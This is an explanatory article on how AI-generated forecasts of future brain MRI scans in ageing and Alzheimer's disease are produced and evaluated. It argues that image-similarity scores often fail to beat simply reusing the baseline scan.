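# Validating AI-Generated Future Brain Scans: Realism, Anatomy and Disease Patterns

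## How future brain scans are generated and what a check can establish

Brain scan forecasting uses a generative model, a program that learns from many existing images how to make new ones, to show how a person's brain may look at a later date. The model usually takes a single magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan and a few facts such as age, sex and diagnosis, and produces a complete three-dimensional scan for a stated future age. Most of the research deals with ageing and Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause of dementia, because both change the brain over years in ways that an ordinary scan records. Anyone relying on such an image needs a way to check it, but some of the available checks establish only that it looks like a scan.

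Many forecasting methods predict a few numbers, such as the future volume of one brain region, rather than an image. According to *Covariate-Conditioned One-Step Diffusion for Multi-Horizon 3D Brain MRI Prediction* (2026), the advantage of an image is that it also shows where the change occurs. *Brain Latent Progression* (Puglisi, Alexander and Ravì, 2025) gives the example of frontotemporal dementia, in which the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, changes shape before it measurably shrinks, so volume measurements alone would not show the early change.

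### What a scan shows, and how Alzheimer's disease changes it

A T1-weighted scan is the standard MRI scan for showing brain structure. White matter (the brain's wiring) appears light, grey matter (where most nerve cell bodies sit) darker, and the fluid in and around the brain nearly black, which makes the borders between structures easy to find. *Centralized Review of Alzheimer’s Disease and Related Dementias Biomedical Repositories* (Jis, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes T1-weighted scans as crucial for tracking atrophy, the loss of brain tissue over time. Software can then label every point of the scan by the structure it belongs to, a step called segmentation. Multiplying the number of points labelled "hippocampus" by the volume of each point gives the volume of the hippocampus in millilitres.

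Alzheimer's disease typically shrinks the hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe that is needed to form new memories. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, thins, especially in the temporal and parietal lobes at the side and back of the head. The ventricles, fluid-filled chambers in the middle of the brain, widen as the surrounding tissue shrinks. The review *Alzheimer's disease* lists tissue loss in the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus, and in the temporoparietal cortex as the key diagnostic features on MRI.

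These changes are small from one year to the next. *Novel insights into brain lipid metabolism in Alzheimer's disease* reports that the hippocampus shrinks by 4.66% a year in patients and 1.41% in healthy controls. *Patterns of progressive atrophy vary with age in Alzheimer's disease patients* reports that the two hippocampi together lost 0.18 mL a year in patients, 0.13 mL in people with mild cognitive impairment (measurable problems with memory or thinking, short of dementia) and 0.06 mL in controls. The whole brain lost about 14, 10 and 6 mL a year in the same groups. Over four years, an average patient's hippocampi therefore lose roughly half a millilitre more than a healthy person's, in a brain of more than a litre. A forecast has to get this difference right, but a difference this small barely changes a score for how alike two whole images are.

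Atrophy also varies considerably around the average. Studies collected in *Lower hippocampal volumes at baseline are associated with higher volume loss* found yearly hippocampal losses ranging from 0.32% to 2.34% in healthy people aged 70 and over. Patients with Alzheimer's disease also differ in where atrophy occurs. *Biological subtypes of Alzheimer disease* (Ferreira, Nordberg and Westman, 2020) pooled studies of brain tissue and brain scans and found the typical form, with loss in both the hippocampus and the association cortex, in only 55% of cases. The others had a limbic-predominant form (concentrated around the hippocampus), a hippocampal-sparing form, or very little atrophy. *Distinct subtypes of Alzheimer’s disease based on patterns of brain atrophy* followed such groups for two years and found that the disease progressed less aggressively in patients whose hippocampus was spared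 or who had no visible atrophy.

Even a real scan is imperfect evidence of what is wrong with someone. The pattern is not unique to Alzheimer's disease, since the hippocampus also shrinks in vascular dementia, frontotemporal lobar degeneration and Parkinson's disease dementia. *The role of brain MR and FDG-PET* adds that a scan may look normal early in Alzheimer's disease and that people without the disease may show the typical atrophy.

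### Where the repeated scans come from

To learn how brains change, a model needs scans of the same people taken years apart. Hospitals rarely collect these systematically, so nearly all the work uses data from a few long-running research studies.

The largest source of data for forecasting has been the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a partnership of public bodies and drug companies that began in the early 2000s. By October 2024 it held data on 5,396 people from 105 centres in the United States and Canada, most of whom return every six to twelve months, according to *Encoding Discordance in the Alzheimer’s Disease A/T/N Framework*. OASIS-3, from Washington University in St. Louis, combines MRI with other scans and clinical records. The Australian Imaging, Biomarkers and Lifestyle study (AIBL) collects similar data. The National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC) pools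 records on more than 50,000 people from research centres across the United States.

ADNI accepts people aged 55 to 90 and excludes anyone with another major neurological disease, a brain tumour, a history of major psychiatric disorder or recent substance abuse, whereas memory clinics also have to see such patients. The centres behind NACC each recruit in their own way, and Jis and colleagues warn that the resulting sample does not represent the US population, with non-Hispanic White participants heavily overrepresented. ADNI's current phase, which began enrolling in 2023, tries to correct the same problem by drawing 50 to 60% of its participants from groups underrepresented in earlier research, but models trained on the older data still reflect the earlier mix of participants.

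### How one system makes a forecast

Puglisi and colleagues published Brain Latent Progression (BrLP) in 2025, and most later work either compares against it or builds on it. They built and tested it on 11,730 T1-weighted scans of 2,805 people (1,990 from ADNI, 573 from OASIS-3 and 242 from AIBL). The later scans were taken an average of 4.3 years after a person's first. They used another 2,257 scans of 962 people from NACC only for testing.

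Before training, software removes the skull from each scan, aligns the brain to a standard template and evens out the brightness. The rest of the process has five parts.

An autoencoder compresses the scan. Its encoder $\mathcal{E}$ reduces an image $x$ to a short code $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, and its decoder $\mathcal{D}$ rebuilds the image from the code. In BrLP, a scan of 122 × 146 × 122 points, about 2.2 million values, becomes a block of 15,360 numbers, known as a latent representation. Working on this block lets the system run on a consumer graphics card. The drawback, as Litrico, Guarnera and colleagues (2025) point out in *Temporally-Aware Diffusion Model for Brain Progression Modelling with Bidirectional Temporal Regularisation*, is that the quality of BrLP's scans depends on how good the autoencoder's features are.

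A diffusion model then learns to generate new codes. During training the procedure adds random noise to a real code, up to 1,000 steps of it, until nothing recognisable remains. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to estimate the noise $\epsilon$ in the spoiled code $z_t$ at step $t$, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2\right].$$

Generation starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise in each of 25 steps. The conditioning, written $c$, is the information that steers the result. Here it covers age, sex, cognitive status and the volumes of five regions that Alzheimer's disease affects (hippocampus, amygdala, cerebral cortex, cerebral white matter and lateral ventricles). At this stage the system can generate a brain for a 76-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease, for example, but it can't reproduce the brain of a specific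 person.

A second network, a ControlNet, makes the output specific to one person. Puglisi and colleagues froze the diffusion model and trained the ControlNet on pairs of scans, each pair showing one person at two ages. The ControlNet learned to guide the denoising with a compressed version of the baseline scan, the real scan from which the forecast starts.

The fourth part is an auxiliary model that predicts the five regional volumes at the target age. If the person has had only one scan, this model is an ordinary regression. If they have had several, BrLP uses Disease Course Mapping, a statistical model that fits the person's own history of volumes to a typical course of the disease. The predicted volumes go into $c$.

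Because generation starts from random noise, two runs for the same person give slightly different brains. BrLP therefore repeats the process $m$ times, averages the resulting codes and decodes the average:

$$\hat{x}^{(B)} = \mathcal{D}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \hat{z}^{(B,i)}\right),$$

where $B$ is the target age. Puglisi and colleagues used 64 runs for most of their experiments, and the spread among the runs doubles as an estimate of uncertainty. The final image is thus a kind of central course. It need not match any single future that the model generated.

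Because the auxiliary model sets the expected hippocampal volume before any image is generated, a generated hippocampus of the right size is partly a success of that model's regression. BrLP also uses the cognitive status recorded at the person's last visit, which nobody knows on the day of the first scan. A test that supplies this eventual diagnosis is easier than the task a doctor faces. Puglisi and colleagues list modelling transitions, for instance from mild impairment to Alzheimer's disease, as future work.

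Newer systems keep this overall design but change its components. *Progression as Latent Drift* (2026) describes compressing, generating and decoding as the standard baseline design. Scardace, Ingala and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion Models for Spatiotemporal Brain MRI Forecasting*, trained BrLP further with scans of tau (a protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease), dementia ratings and a genetic risk factor. Their version uses only the diagnosis from the baseline visit, so it does not need a later one. Wan, Jafrasteh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomically Guided Latent Diffusion for Brain MRI Progression Modeling*, removed both the ControlNet and the auxiliary model as needless complexity. They also argue that BrLP makes poor use of inputs such as age and diagnosis, because their own model's output was 3.5 to 31.5 times more sensitive to changes in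 them. Litrico and colleagues generate only the difference between the baseline and future scans and add it to the baseline scan, so the model does not have to redraw the whole brain.

Two older families of models are still in use. Generative adversarial networks pair a generator, which makes images, with a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish them from real ones. *Degenerative adversarial neuroimage nets for brain scan simulations* (Ravi, Blumberg and colleagues, 2022) used this method to simulate ageing brains, with extra penalties for tissue that grew denser with age. Adversarial training alone rewards realistic images, whether or not they show the right future, and *4DLoG* (2026) notes that such networks are often unstable in training and lack varied output. Deformation models instead warp the baseline scan into its predicted later shape. This preserves the person's anatomy,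 but Wan and colleagues consider the assumption that the same structures persist in the same arrangement too restrictive.

### What the images are for

The most direct use of forecast scans is earlier risk assessment. *Advances in the use of structural and diffusion magnetic resonance imaging* reports that abnormal hippocampal loss can appear eight years before a clinical Alzheimer's diagnosis, so a good forecast might identify people at high risk during that time.

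Forecasts could also help drug trials recruit people who are likely to decline fast. Some phase 3 trials in Alzheimer's disease have used the volumes of the whole brain, ventricles or hippocampus to judge whether a treatment works, according to *Enhanced monitoring of Alzheimer's disease brain atrophy using composite value ratios*. If many participants would have declined slowly even without the drug, a two-year trial may find no difference between drug and placebo even when the drug helps.

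A more ambitious proposal is the virtual placebo, which simulates how treated patients would have fared without the drug and compares that with their actual outcomes. Puglisi and colleagues suggest using "digital twins" of trial participants in this way to reduce reliance on untreated control groups. The European project SYNTHIA's *Alzheimer's Disease* programme is investigating whether synthetic data can supply realistic control arms, though its data include much more than MRI.

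These uses need different kinds of accuracy. A simulated placebo group might work if its forecasts are right on average, because errors for individuals would cancel out. A doctor telling one person what to expect needs the forecast for that person to be right.

### Four questions about one patient

Imagine a 72-year-old woman recently diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease. Her two hippocampi together measure 6.0 mL. A model uses her baseline scan to generate a forecast of her scan at age 76. She then has a real follow-up scan at that age.

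Her neurologist might begin by checking *realism*, which is whether the image looks like a real scan of any person's brain. An image passes if it has sharp edges, natural texture and the right shades of grey. A scan of a different woman would therefore pass, as would her own scan from four years earlier.

*Anatomical plausibility* is a stricter requirement, met only if the structures in the image could exist in a human head, in size, shape and position. A forecast might have flawless texture but show a ventricle wall in an impossible place, or a strip of cortex that cuts through a fold instead of following the surface. Wan and colleagues cite earlier work by their co-author Jafrasteh, in which synthetic scans of near-perfect visual quality still contained subtle anatomical errors that human experts and the usual scores had difficulty detecting.

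*Disease consistency* means that the changes between the two ages follow the known pattern and pace of the disease. For example, a forecast for a patient with Alzheimer's disease might show that her hippocampi have grown and her ventricles have narrowed. Such a brain is anatomically possible, and some healthy person may have one like it, but the forecast would fail this check because Alzheimer's shrinks the hippocampi and widens the ventricles.

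Suppose her forecast does all of this well. The hippocampi have shrunk at the typical patient's rate of 4.66% a year, to about 5.0 mL. The ventricles are wider, the temporal cortex is thinner, and a radiologist would see nothing odd in the scan.

The real scan shows that she has the hippocampal-sparing form of the disease. Her cortex has thinned, but her hippocampi have shrunk only at the healthy rate of 1.41% a year and measure about 5.7 mL. The forecast predicted three times the actual hippocampal loss, so its volume was off by 0.7 mL. Using the unchanged baseline scan as the prediction would have been off by only 0.3 mL. The forecast image is realistic, plausible and typical of Alzheimer's disease, but it fails on *individual accuracy*, which is whether the forecast matches what later happened in that person's brain.

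Her case is hypothetical but plausible. Based on the pooled figure from Ferreira and colleagues, a model that gave every patient the typical pattern would always pass a check for disease consistency, but the pattern would be wrong for about 45% of them. A check that rewards typical decline would also mark down a forecast that correctly spared her hippocampi, because it would look unusual beside the average patient. So neither disease consistency nor a pleasing appearance can replace a comparison with the follow-up scan.

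One wrong prediction does not prove that the model is bad. These systems learn a distribution $p(x_{fut} \mid x_{cur}, c, \Delta t)$ over the future scans that are possible given the current scan $x_{cur}$, the conditioning information $c$ and the elapsed time $\Delta t$. Scardace and colleagues treat a person's future as a spread of plausible outcomes because treatments, habits and other illnesses that the model has no record of can alter it. If two futures were equally likely for this woman, even a perfect model could have generated the one that did not happen. Measuring individual accuracy therefore takes many people and many follow-up scans, and the result describes how accurate the model's past predictions have been.

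The checks also differ in when they can be done. A radiologist can judge realism and plausibility as soon as the model generates the image. Individual accuracy can't be checked until there is a follow-up scan, so researchers test on archives, where they can forecast from an old scan and compare the result with a newer one. A patient in the clinic today has no later scan to compare, so her doctor can rely only on evidence that the model did well for other people. That evidence is weaker the less those people resemble her.

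Even an accurate image may not help with a decision. Suppose the forecast for this woman had been right to a tenth of a millilitre, and the question was whether to enrol her in a trial for fast decliners. Her neurologist already knows her age, her diagnosis and the present size of her hippocampi. If those facts alone lead to the same choice, the image has added nothing to the decision. Puglisi and colleagues found something similar when they ranked people by predicted hippocampal loss over two years. A regression on the baseline data, with no generated scan, identified more of the fast decliners than BrLP did.

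## Comparing a forecast with the scan taken later

Researchers use archived scans to measure individual accuracy, comparing each forecast point by point with the person's later scan. Papers on brain forecasting usually report the result as mean squared error, peak signal-to-noise ratio or structural similarity. A model that returns the baseline scan unchanged does well on all three, because most of a brain looks the same two years later. A forecast's score therefore means little without the baseline scan's score for comparison.

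### Mean squared error, PSNR and SSIM

Let $x$ be the real follow-up scan, $\hat{x}$ the forecast and $N$ the number of points in each. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference in brightness:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2.$$

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same error on a logarithmic scale, in decibels (dB), relative to the range of brightness values $R$:

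$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{R^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}.$$

Higher is better, and halving the MSE adds about 3 dB.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{\hat{x}} + c_1)(2\sigma_{x\hat{x}} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{\hat{x}}^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{\hat{x}}^2 + c_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ is variance, and the covariance $\sigma_{x\hat{x}}$ is high when the two images get lighter and darker in the same places. *Physics-Grounded Disentangled Flow Modeling for Brain Disease Progression Trajectory* (2026) uses the usual constants, $c_1 = (0.01R)^2$ and $c_2 = (0.03R)^2$, which keep the fraction stable where an image is nearly black or flat. Software normally applies the formula in a small window around each point and averages the results, which gives a score of 1 for identical images.

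All three scores compare points at the same position in the two images, so the images have to line up, but a person's head is never in exactly the same position for two scans. Suppose a forecast is shifted by one point, and this changes the brightness of 5% of the points, those along the edges of structures, by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The MSE is then 0.0045, although no tissue has changed. Researchers therefore align both scans to a template first. *ProgFormer* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses an affine alignment, which can shift, rotate, stretch and shear the whole brain but cannot reshape individual regions separately. An alignment flexible enough to warp one scan exactly onto the other would remove the atrophy along with the misalignment.

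Empty space around the head raises a brain scan's average SSIM because it is black in both images and scores 1. If half the volume is empty, a brain that scores 0.90 gives an average of 0.95. Noise also lowers SSIM far more than blur does. For example, the real texture in a patch of white matter might have a standard deviation of 0.02 on the 0 to 1 intensity scale. A forecast that reproduces this texture exactly but adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 scores 0.40 there, while one that removes the texture scores 0.69.

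*M3-Score* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera, 2026) cites tests on medical images in which SSIM underestimated blurring and both SSIM and PSNR missed local structural errors. It also cites earlier researchers who advise against using PSNR for synthetic MRI because it depends so much on how the brightness was normalised.

Sources disagree about how much an overall shift in brightness affects SSIM. *3D-GlioPREDICT* (2026), which forecasts scans of brain tumour patients after radiotherapy, treats the score as fairly robust to such shifts. Nishankar and colleagues cite evidence that a constant shift strongly affects the score in unnormalised scans. Both results are possible under the formula because the effect depends on the original brightness. Adding 0.1 to a patch with a mean brightness of 0.5 lowers SSIM's brightness factor only to 0.98, but adding it to dark fluid at 0.05 lowers the factor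 to 0.60.

### Why the unchanged scan is hard to beat

The no-change forecast uses the baseline scan as the prediction. Suppose that over a few years only 1% of the points in a scan change, each by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The no-change forecast is wrong only at those points, so its MSE is $0.01 \times 0.3^2 = 0.0009$. A second forecast predicts every change correctly but adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 everywhere, so its MSE is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$.

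| Forecast | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.0009 | 30.5 dB |
| Every change right, noise of 0.05 everywhere | 0.0025 | 26.0 dB |
| Changes of the right size at the wrong 1% of points | 0.0018 | 27.4 dB |
| Half of each change, in the right place, no noise | 0.0002 | 36.5 dB |

The forecast that predicted every change correctly ranks last, below one that put the atrophy in entirely the wrong place. It would rank above the unchanged scan only if the noise fell below 0.03.

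The half-change forecast does well because MSE favours a blend of possible futures over a realistic example of one. Suppose a person is equally likely to undergo the full change or no change. Predicting half the change gives an MSE of about 0.0002 in either case. A model that picks one of the two futures at random, with equal odds, is exactly right half the time and has an MSE of 0.0009 the other half, so it averages 0.00045. Puglisi and colleagues average 64 runs for most of their forecasts, and some of the resulting accuracy comes from this effect.

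SSIM mostly reflects whose brain an image shows. *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures* (2026) used similarity scores to match scans of the same person across collections. On ADNI data, SSIM matched people perfectly, whether they were healthy or had mild impairment or dementia. The matching also worked for scans taken up to 108 months apart. A forecast that starts from the person's own scan would therefore have most of this similarity even if it predicted no change.

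### Studies that report a no-change forecast

The clearest tests come from outside dementia research. *CRONOS* (Disch, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared its model with four established networks and with the patient's last available scan. It used MRI of the beating heart, CT of blood flow after a stroke, and repeated MRI of people with glioma, a type of brain tumour. The last scan scored higher than all four networks on the heart and stroke images. On the glioma scans it scored higher than three of them, and the fourth, ViViT, ran out of memory. On the heart images, the last scan reached 28.9 dB, the best of the four networks 20.7 dB, and the two versions of CRONOS about 30 dB. On the glioma scans, the last scan reached 21.6 dB, the best network 17.7 dB, and CRONOS about 22.5 dB.

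The four networks were weak baselines, since their SSIM rarely passed 0.5 and they evidently failed to reproduce even the anatomy that stayed the same. CRONOS also beat the unchanged scan. But on glioma, the closest of the three to a slow brain disease, its lead of about 0.9 dB was no larger than the variation between training runs, and the test set had only 14 images.

*Temporal Flow Matching for Learning Spatio-Temporal Trajectories in 4D Longitudinal Medical Imaging* (2025), from the same Heidelberg group, uses the term "static bias" for the way unchanged anatomy dominates the scores. On glioma, its model beat the baseline of reusing the last scan as the forecast by 2.2 dB in PSNR, but by only 0.4 points in SSIM on a 100-point scale, with a spread of 1.2 points between runs.

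The no-change scores in the two Heidelberg papers differ slightly even on datasets with the same names, such as 28.9 and 28.5 dB on the heart images. The group hid some of the earlier frames to imitate missing visits, and the no-change score depends on which frames remain. A no-change score is therefore valid only for the exact test set used to compute it.

Two brain MRI studies compared a forecast with the earlier scan indirectly. One of them, *Predicting before Reconstruction* (2025), tested both as aids to faster scanning, in which the machine records only part of the signal and software fills in the rest with the help of another image. That image was either the person's earlier scan or a forecast made from it. When scanning was four times faster than normal, the two did about equally well (36.9 dB with the earlier scan, 36.8 dB with the forecast). At twelve times faster, the forecast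 did better, with 32.0 dB against 31.2 dB, though the spread among test images was about 5.5 dB. In the examples shown, the forecast helped when the brain had changed a lot and made little difference when it had not.

*Bayesian Tensor-on-Tensor Varying Coefficient Model for Forecasting Alzheimer's Disease Progression* (2026) used the brain-age gap, which is the age that software estimates from a scan minus the person's real age. Forecast images for month 12 estimated the later gap better than the early scan did, and the advantage was largest in people with Alzheimer's disease. Both results fit the worked example, in which a forecast can improve most on the early scan where the brain changes most.

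Studies of models that forecast whole-brain scans in dementia usually compare the models only with each other. Puglisi and colleagues reported that BrLP had 62% lower MSE on average and 22% higher SSIM than three earlier systems: DaniNet, the adversarial network of Ravi and colleagues; CounterSynth, which deforms the baseline scan; and SADM, a diffusion model that can use several earlier scans.

Ding and colleagues later ran several of these models with identical preprocessing. On ADNI, with one scan as input, CounterSynth, the deformation model, reached 26.2 dB and BrLP reached 25.9 dB. Their new model, ProgFormer, reached 26.4 dB, a lead of only 0.2 dB when scores varied by about 2 dB from scan to scan. A gain over another model also depends partly on how well that model was trained. Using the unchanged input scan as the forecast requires no training, so it is a steadier reference, but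 Ding and colleagues do not report its score.

### High similarity, weak prediction of change

The widest gap between image similarity and predicted change comes from *Forecasting Future Anatomies* by Farki, Moradi and colleagues (2025). They trained five neural networks to predict a person's scan 24 months ahead. The larger training set had 2,746 pairs of scans from 1,255 ADNI participants, with pairs starting at various visits. The smaller set had 1,191 pairs, all starting at the first visit. They tested the networks on 140 other ADNI participants and 173 people from the Australian AIBL study.

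Besides the usual scores they computed a change correlation. For each person they subtracted the baseline scan from the real follow-up scan to get the real change, and from the forecast to get the predicted change:

$$\Delta = x_{t+24} - x_t, \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \hat{x}_{t+24} - x_t.$$

They then correlated the two maps across all points in the brain and averaged over people. These are the ADNI results for the networks trained on the larger set:

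| Network | MSE (× 10⁻⁴) | PSNR | SSIM | Change correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U²-Net | 3.27 | 31.3 dB | 0.990 | 0.241 |
| UNETR | 3.39 | 31.0 dB | 0.989 | 0.231 |
| UNet | 4.23 | 30.3 dB | 0.987 | 0.202 |
| ODE-UNet | 5.02 | 29.1 dB | 0.987 | 0.253 |
| Time-Embedding UNet | 5.41 | 29.5 dB | 0.988 | 0.126 |

The networks have nearly the same SSIM. The change correlation ranges from 0.13 to 0.25, and even at 0.25 the predicted map accounts for about 6% of the variation in the real one. ODE-UNet, which models change as a continuous process over time, has the lowest PSNR but the highest change correlation. Farki and colleagues conclude that a low MSE alone may not indicate a good prediction.

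The type of image also explains much of the SSIM of 0.99. The networks forecast maps of grey-matter density rather than ordinary T1-weighted scans. Farki and colleagues had fitted these maps to a common template, smoothed them over 4 mm and reduced them to points 4 mm apart. At that spacing, a 3 mL hippocampus takes up about 47 points. Smoothing removes most of the fine texture and noise that lower SSIM, so the 0.99 is not comparable with the 0.91 to 0.94 that Ding and colleagues found on scans with points 2.25 mm apart.

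PSNR is no easier to compare between studies. With a brightness range of 1, an MSE of 3.27 × 10⁻⁴ corresponds to a PSNR of 34.9 dB, so the reported 31.3 dB must come from a narrower range or a different set of points.

The table in *Forecasting Future Anatomies* has no row for the no-change forecast, so readers can't tell whether 31.3 dB is better than copying the earlier scan. Without that comparison, it is also unclear why errors were mostly lower on AIBL than on ADNI. Farki and colleagues interpret this as good generalisation, but errors would also be lower if the AIBL participants had changed less. They also extrapolated the 24-month AIBL target from scans taken at 18 months.

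Change correlation can't replace the comparison with a no-change forecast, because that forecast predicts zero change everywhere and its correlation is therefore undefined. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the predicted change is the right size, so a forecast that predicts one tenth of the real change at every point scores a perfect 1.

### How removing noise can look like a forecast

Noise in the baseline scan also distorts every score that subtracts that scan. Suppose a person's brain does not change over two years. The two scans still differ because each contains its own random noise, with variance $\sigma^2$, so the no-change forecast has an MSE of $2\sigma^2$. Software that removes all the noise from the baseline scan but does not model ageing has an MSE of $\sigma^2$, which is 3 dB better than the no-change forecast.

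The cleaned image also gets a high change correlation. Both the predicted and measured change calculations subtract the same baseline scan, so the predicted change is just the baseline noise with its sign reversed, and the measured change contains that same reversed noise. When the brain has not changed, the correlation is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

Real change lowers that figure but doesn't remove the problem. If the true change varies across the brain as much as the noise in one scan does, the noise-cleaning software scores 0.58, the same as a model that predicts the true change perfectly and adds it to the baseline scan. Some of the 0.25 that Farki and colleagues report could therefore come from noise removal, although their smoothing had already taken out much of the noise. Measuring the real change from a repeat scan taken on the same day as the baseline would help, because the two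 calculations would then no longer share noise.

*BrainG3N* (2026) partly addresses this problem by generating a forecast for zero years ahead and subtracting that image, instead of the real baseline scan, from the forecasts for one, two and five years. Changes that the generator makes to every image then mostly cancel out. In two people from ADNI whose scans the model had not seen, the remaining differences grew with the interval and lay mainly along the cortex and ventricles, where ageing normally shows. These results show that the model responds to elapsed time, but checking whether the response is right for those two people requires their real follow-up scans.

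### Identity collapse

Feng, Wang and colleagues, in *Progression as Latent Drift*, use the term "identity collapse" for a model that learns mostly to reproduce the present brain. They write the compressed code of the future scan as

$$z_{fut} = z_{cur} + \delta + \eta,$$

where $z_{cur}$ is the code of the current scan, $\delta$ the change due to disease and $\eta$ imaging noise. Over one year, they note, disease may account for less than 1% of the total variance in volume. A model that has to produce all of $z_{fut}$ can thus get rid of nearly all its error by copying $z_{cur}$, and the little that remains gives it a weak signal to learn from.

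As evidence, they trained a model to predict the whole future code $z_{fut}$ and mapped where in the brain the training procedure corrected its predictions. The corrections spread over the whole volume. When the model had to predict only the difference $\Delta z = z_{fut} - z_{cur}$, the corrections were concentrated around regions such as the hippocampus.

The argument is plausible, but it concerns how easily a model learns, and it does not prove that direct prediction must fail. If a network's output is the current code plus some correction $g$, then

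$$\lVert (z_{cur} + g) - z_{fut} \rVert^2 = \lVert g - \Delta z \rVert^2,$$

so under squared error the two targets have the same best answer. *Temporal Flow Matching* likewise treats its own switch to predicting differences as a mathematical change of output. Copying is the best answer only when the change is unpredictable.

The theorem in *Progression as Latent Drift* concerns a second problem, noise, which it shows will make a smooth network trained on the differences spread false change across the whole brain. The proof assumes that the network fits every training example exactly, including the noise, and that there is a fixed limit on how steeply its output can change. With enough data these assumptions conflict, because fitting two nearly identical patients with different noise would require a steeper change than the limit allows. A network that cannot fit the noise tends towards the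 average difference, which is the true change if the noise has a mean of zero. The theorem is best taken as a warning about overfitting on small datasets.

To suppress the noise, Feng and colleagues round small changes in the code to zero. They prove that this recovers the true pattern if disease affects only a few coordinates of the code and, in effect, the smallest real change is more than twice the largest noise. Slow shrinkage across much of the brain may meet neither condition.

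The test used 1,140 pairs of scans, taken up to 48 months apart, from 342 people in ADNI and AIBL. Difference SSIM in the table is the SSIM between two change maps, made by subtracting the current scan from the forecast and from the real follow-up. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones, and lower scores mean a closer match.

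| Model | FID | Plain SSIM | Difference SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 12.1 | 0.961 | 0.771 |
| Latent Drift (their model) | 13.9 | 0.948 | 0.820 |
| BrLP | 19.6 | 0.857 | 0.806 |
| NeuroAR | 22.3 | 0.855 | 0.813 |
| I2I-DiT | 25.7 | 0.798 | 0.780 |
| RQ-Transformer | 27.7 | 0.751 | 0.707 |
| VQGAN | 30.1 | 0.861 | 0.763 |
| Palette | 46.7 | 0.809 | 0.803 |

CycleGAN, an adversarial network that translates images from one set into the style of another, had the best FID and plain SSIM but ranked sixth of eight on difference SSIM. Feng and colleagues take this to mean that it mainly reproduced static anatomy, which is the most likely explanation.

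Difference SSIM can still give a high score to a forecast of no change. The change map for such a forecast is all zeros, which SSIM scores highly where the real map is nearly flat. The zeros score 0.90 if the measured change in a window varies by 1% of the brightness range, and 0.82, the same as Latent Drift, if it varies by 1.4%. The table has no no-change row, so it is unclear whether any of the eight models beat the unchanged scan even on this score, which is meant to detect copying. The paper's appendix also describes converting the MRI scans to Hounsfield units, the density scale of CT, which has no meaning for MRI. SSIM's constants depend on the brightness range, so the conversion makes the absolute scores harder to interpret.

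Feng and colleagues also tracked how similar each forecast stayed to the baseline scan over four years. A real brain grows less like its baseline over time, so a forecast that stays too similar is probably a copy. By this test, they judged Palette and I2I-DiT to be near-copies. That diagnosis is doubtful, because a near-copy of the baseline should have a high plain SSIM against the real follow-up, and these two models had among the lowest.

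The regional check is easier to interpret. It divides the amount of change the model produced by the ideal amount for the hippocampus, cerebellum and ventricles, whose rates of change differ by a factor of up to 23. A perfect ratio is 1, and a copy of the earlier scan would get 0. Latent Drift's ratios were between 0.93 and 1.18, while the other models' ratios were 2.6 to 5.8 times further from 1. A ratio near 1 is still possible when the forecasts for individual patients are wrong. For example, if one patient loses 2% of a structure and another loses 6%, forecasting 4% for both gives a pooled ratio of exactly 1.

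### What a good paired comparison includes

A good comparison scores both the pattern and the size of the change itself. Change correlation measures the pattern, and a ratio like the regional one measures the size. Another option, used in *3D-GlioPREDICT* and *AD-DAE* (2025), is to compute the warp that carries one scan onto the other, which avoids subtracting brightness. The warp's Jacobian determinant is the factor by which each small piece of tissue has grown or shrunk, so a value of 0.95 means a local loss of 5%. *AD-DAE* compares the warp for the forecast with the warp for the real follow-up, so scanner noise matters less, though the result depends on the quality of the warping software.

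*BrainPath* (2025) trained a separate network to estimate the age difference between two scans, then applied it to each baseline scan and its forecast. A forecast that merely copies the baseline should show almost no age difference and so fail. But the test checks only whether the brain aged by the intended number of years, so a forecast could pass even if its pattern of ageing doesn't match that person's.

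The comparison should also break results down by the time between scans. Suppose the affected points in the worked example change by 0.075 a year, reaching 0.3 after four years. The no-change forecast then scores 42.5 dB at one year and 30.5 dB at four. If most test pairs are one year apart, a model can hardly beat copying the earlier scan, and a single average over all intervals doesn't show whether it does better than copying over longer ones. *3D-GlioPREDICT* grouped its cases by follow-up time and compared accuracy between the groups.

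A fair comparison over long intervals also requires giving every model the same access to real scans. Ding and colleagues show one person's scans forecast for ages 85, 87 and 89 from a scan at age 81, with errors building up in the models compared with ProgFormer. For the later ages, each of those models worked from its own previous forecast, while ProgFormer could still use the real scan from age 81.

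Every table of results should include the unchanged baseline scan. For models that compress the scan, the table should also include the baseline after the same compression and rebuilding, to separate the loss this causes from errors in the forecast. Kapoor, Macke and Baumgartner (2025) found in *MRExtrap* that compressing and rebuilding ADNI scans, with no forecasting, reduced the mean SSIM to 0.95.

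Kapoor and colleagues also tried a forecast that adds the average yearly change in the training data to each person's compressed scan. In 178 people, over two to four years, it predicted regional volumes about as well as two networks that estimated a rate for each person, though the better method varied by region. They recommend the average-change forecast as a baseline. A model that beats the unchanged scan but not this baseline has learned how brains usually age, but has not been shown to predict how a particular person's brain will differ from that average.

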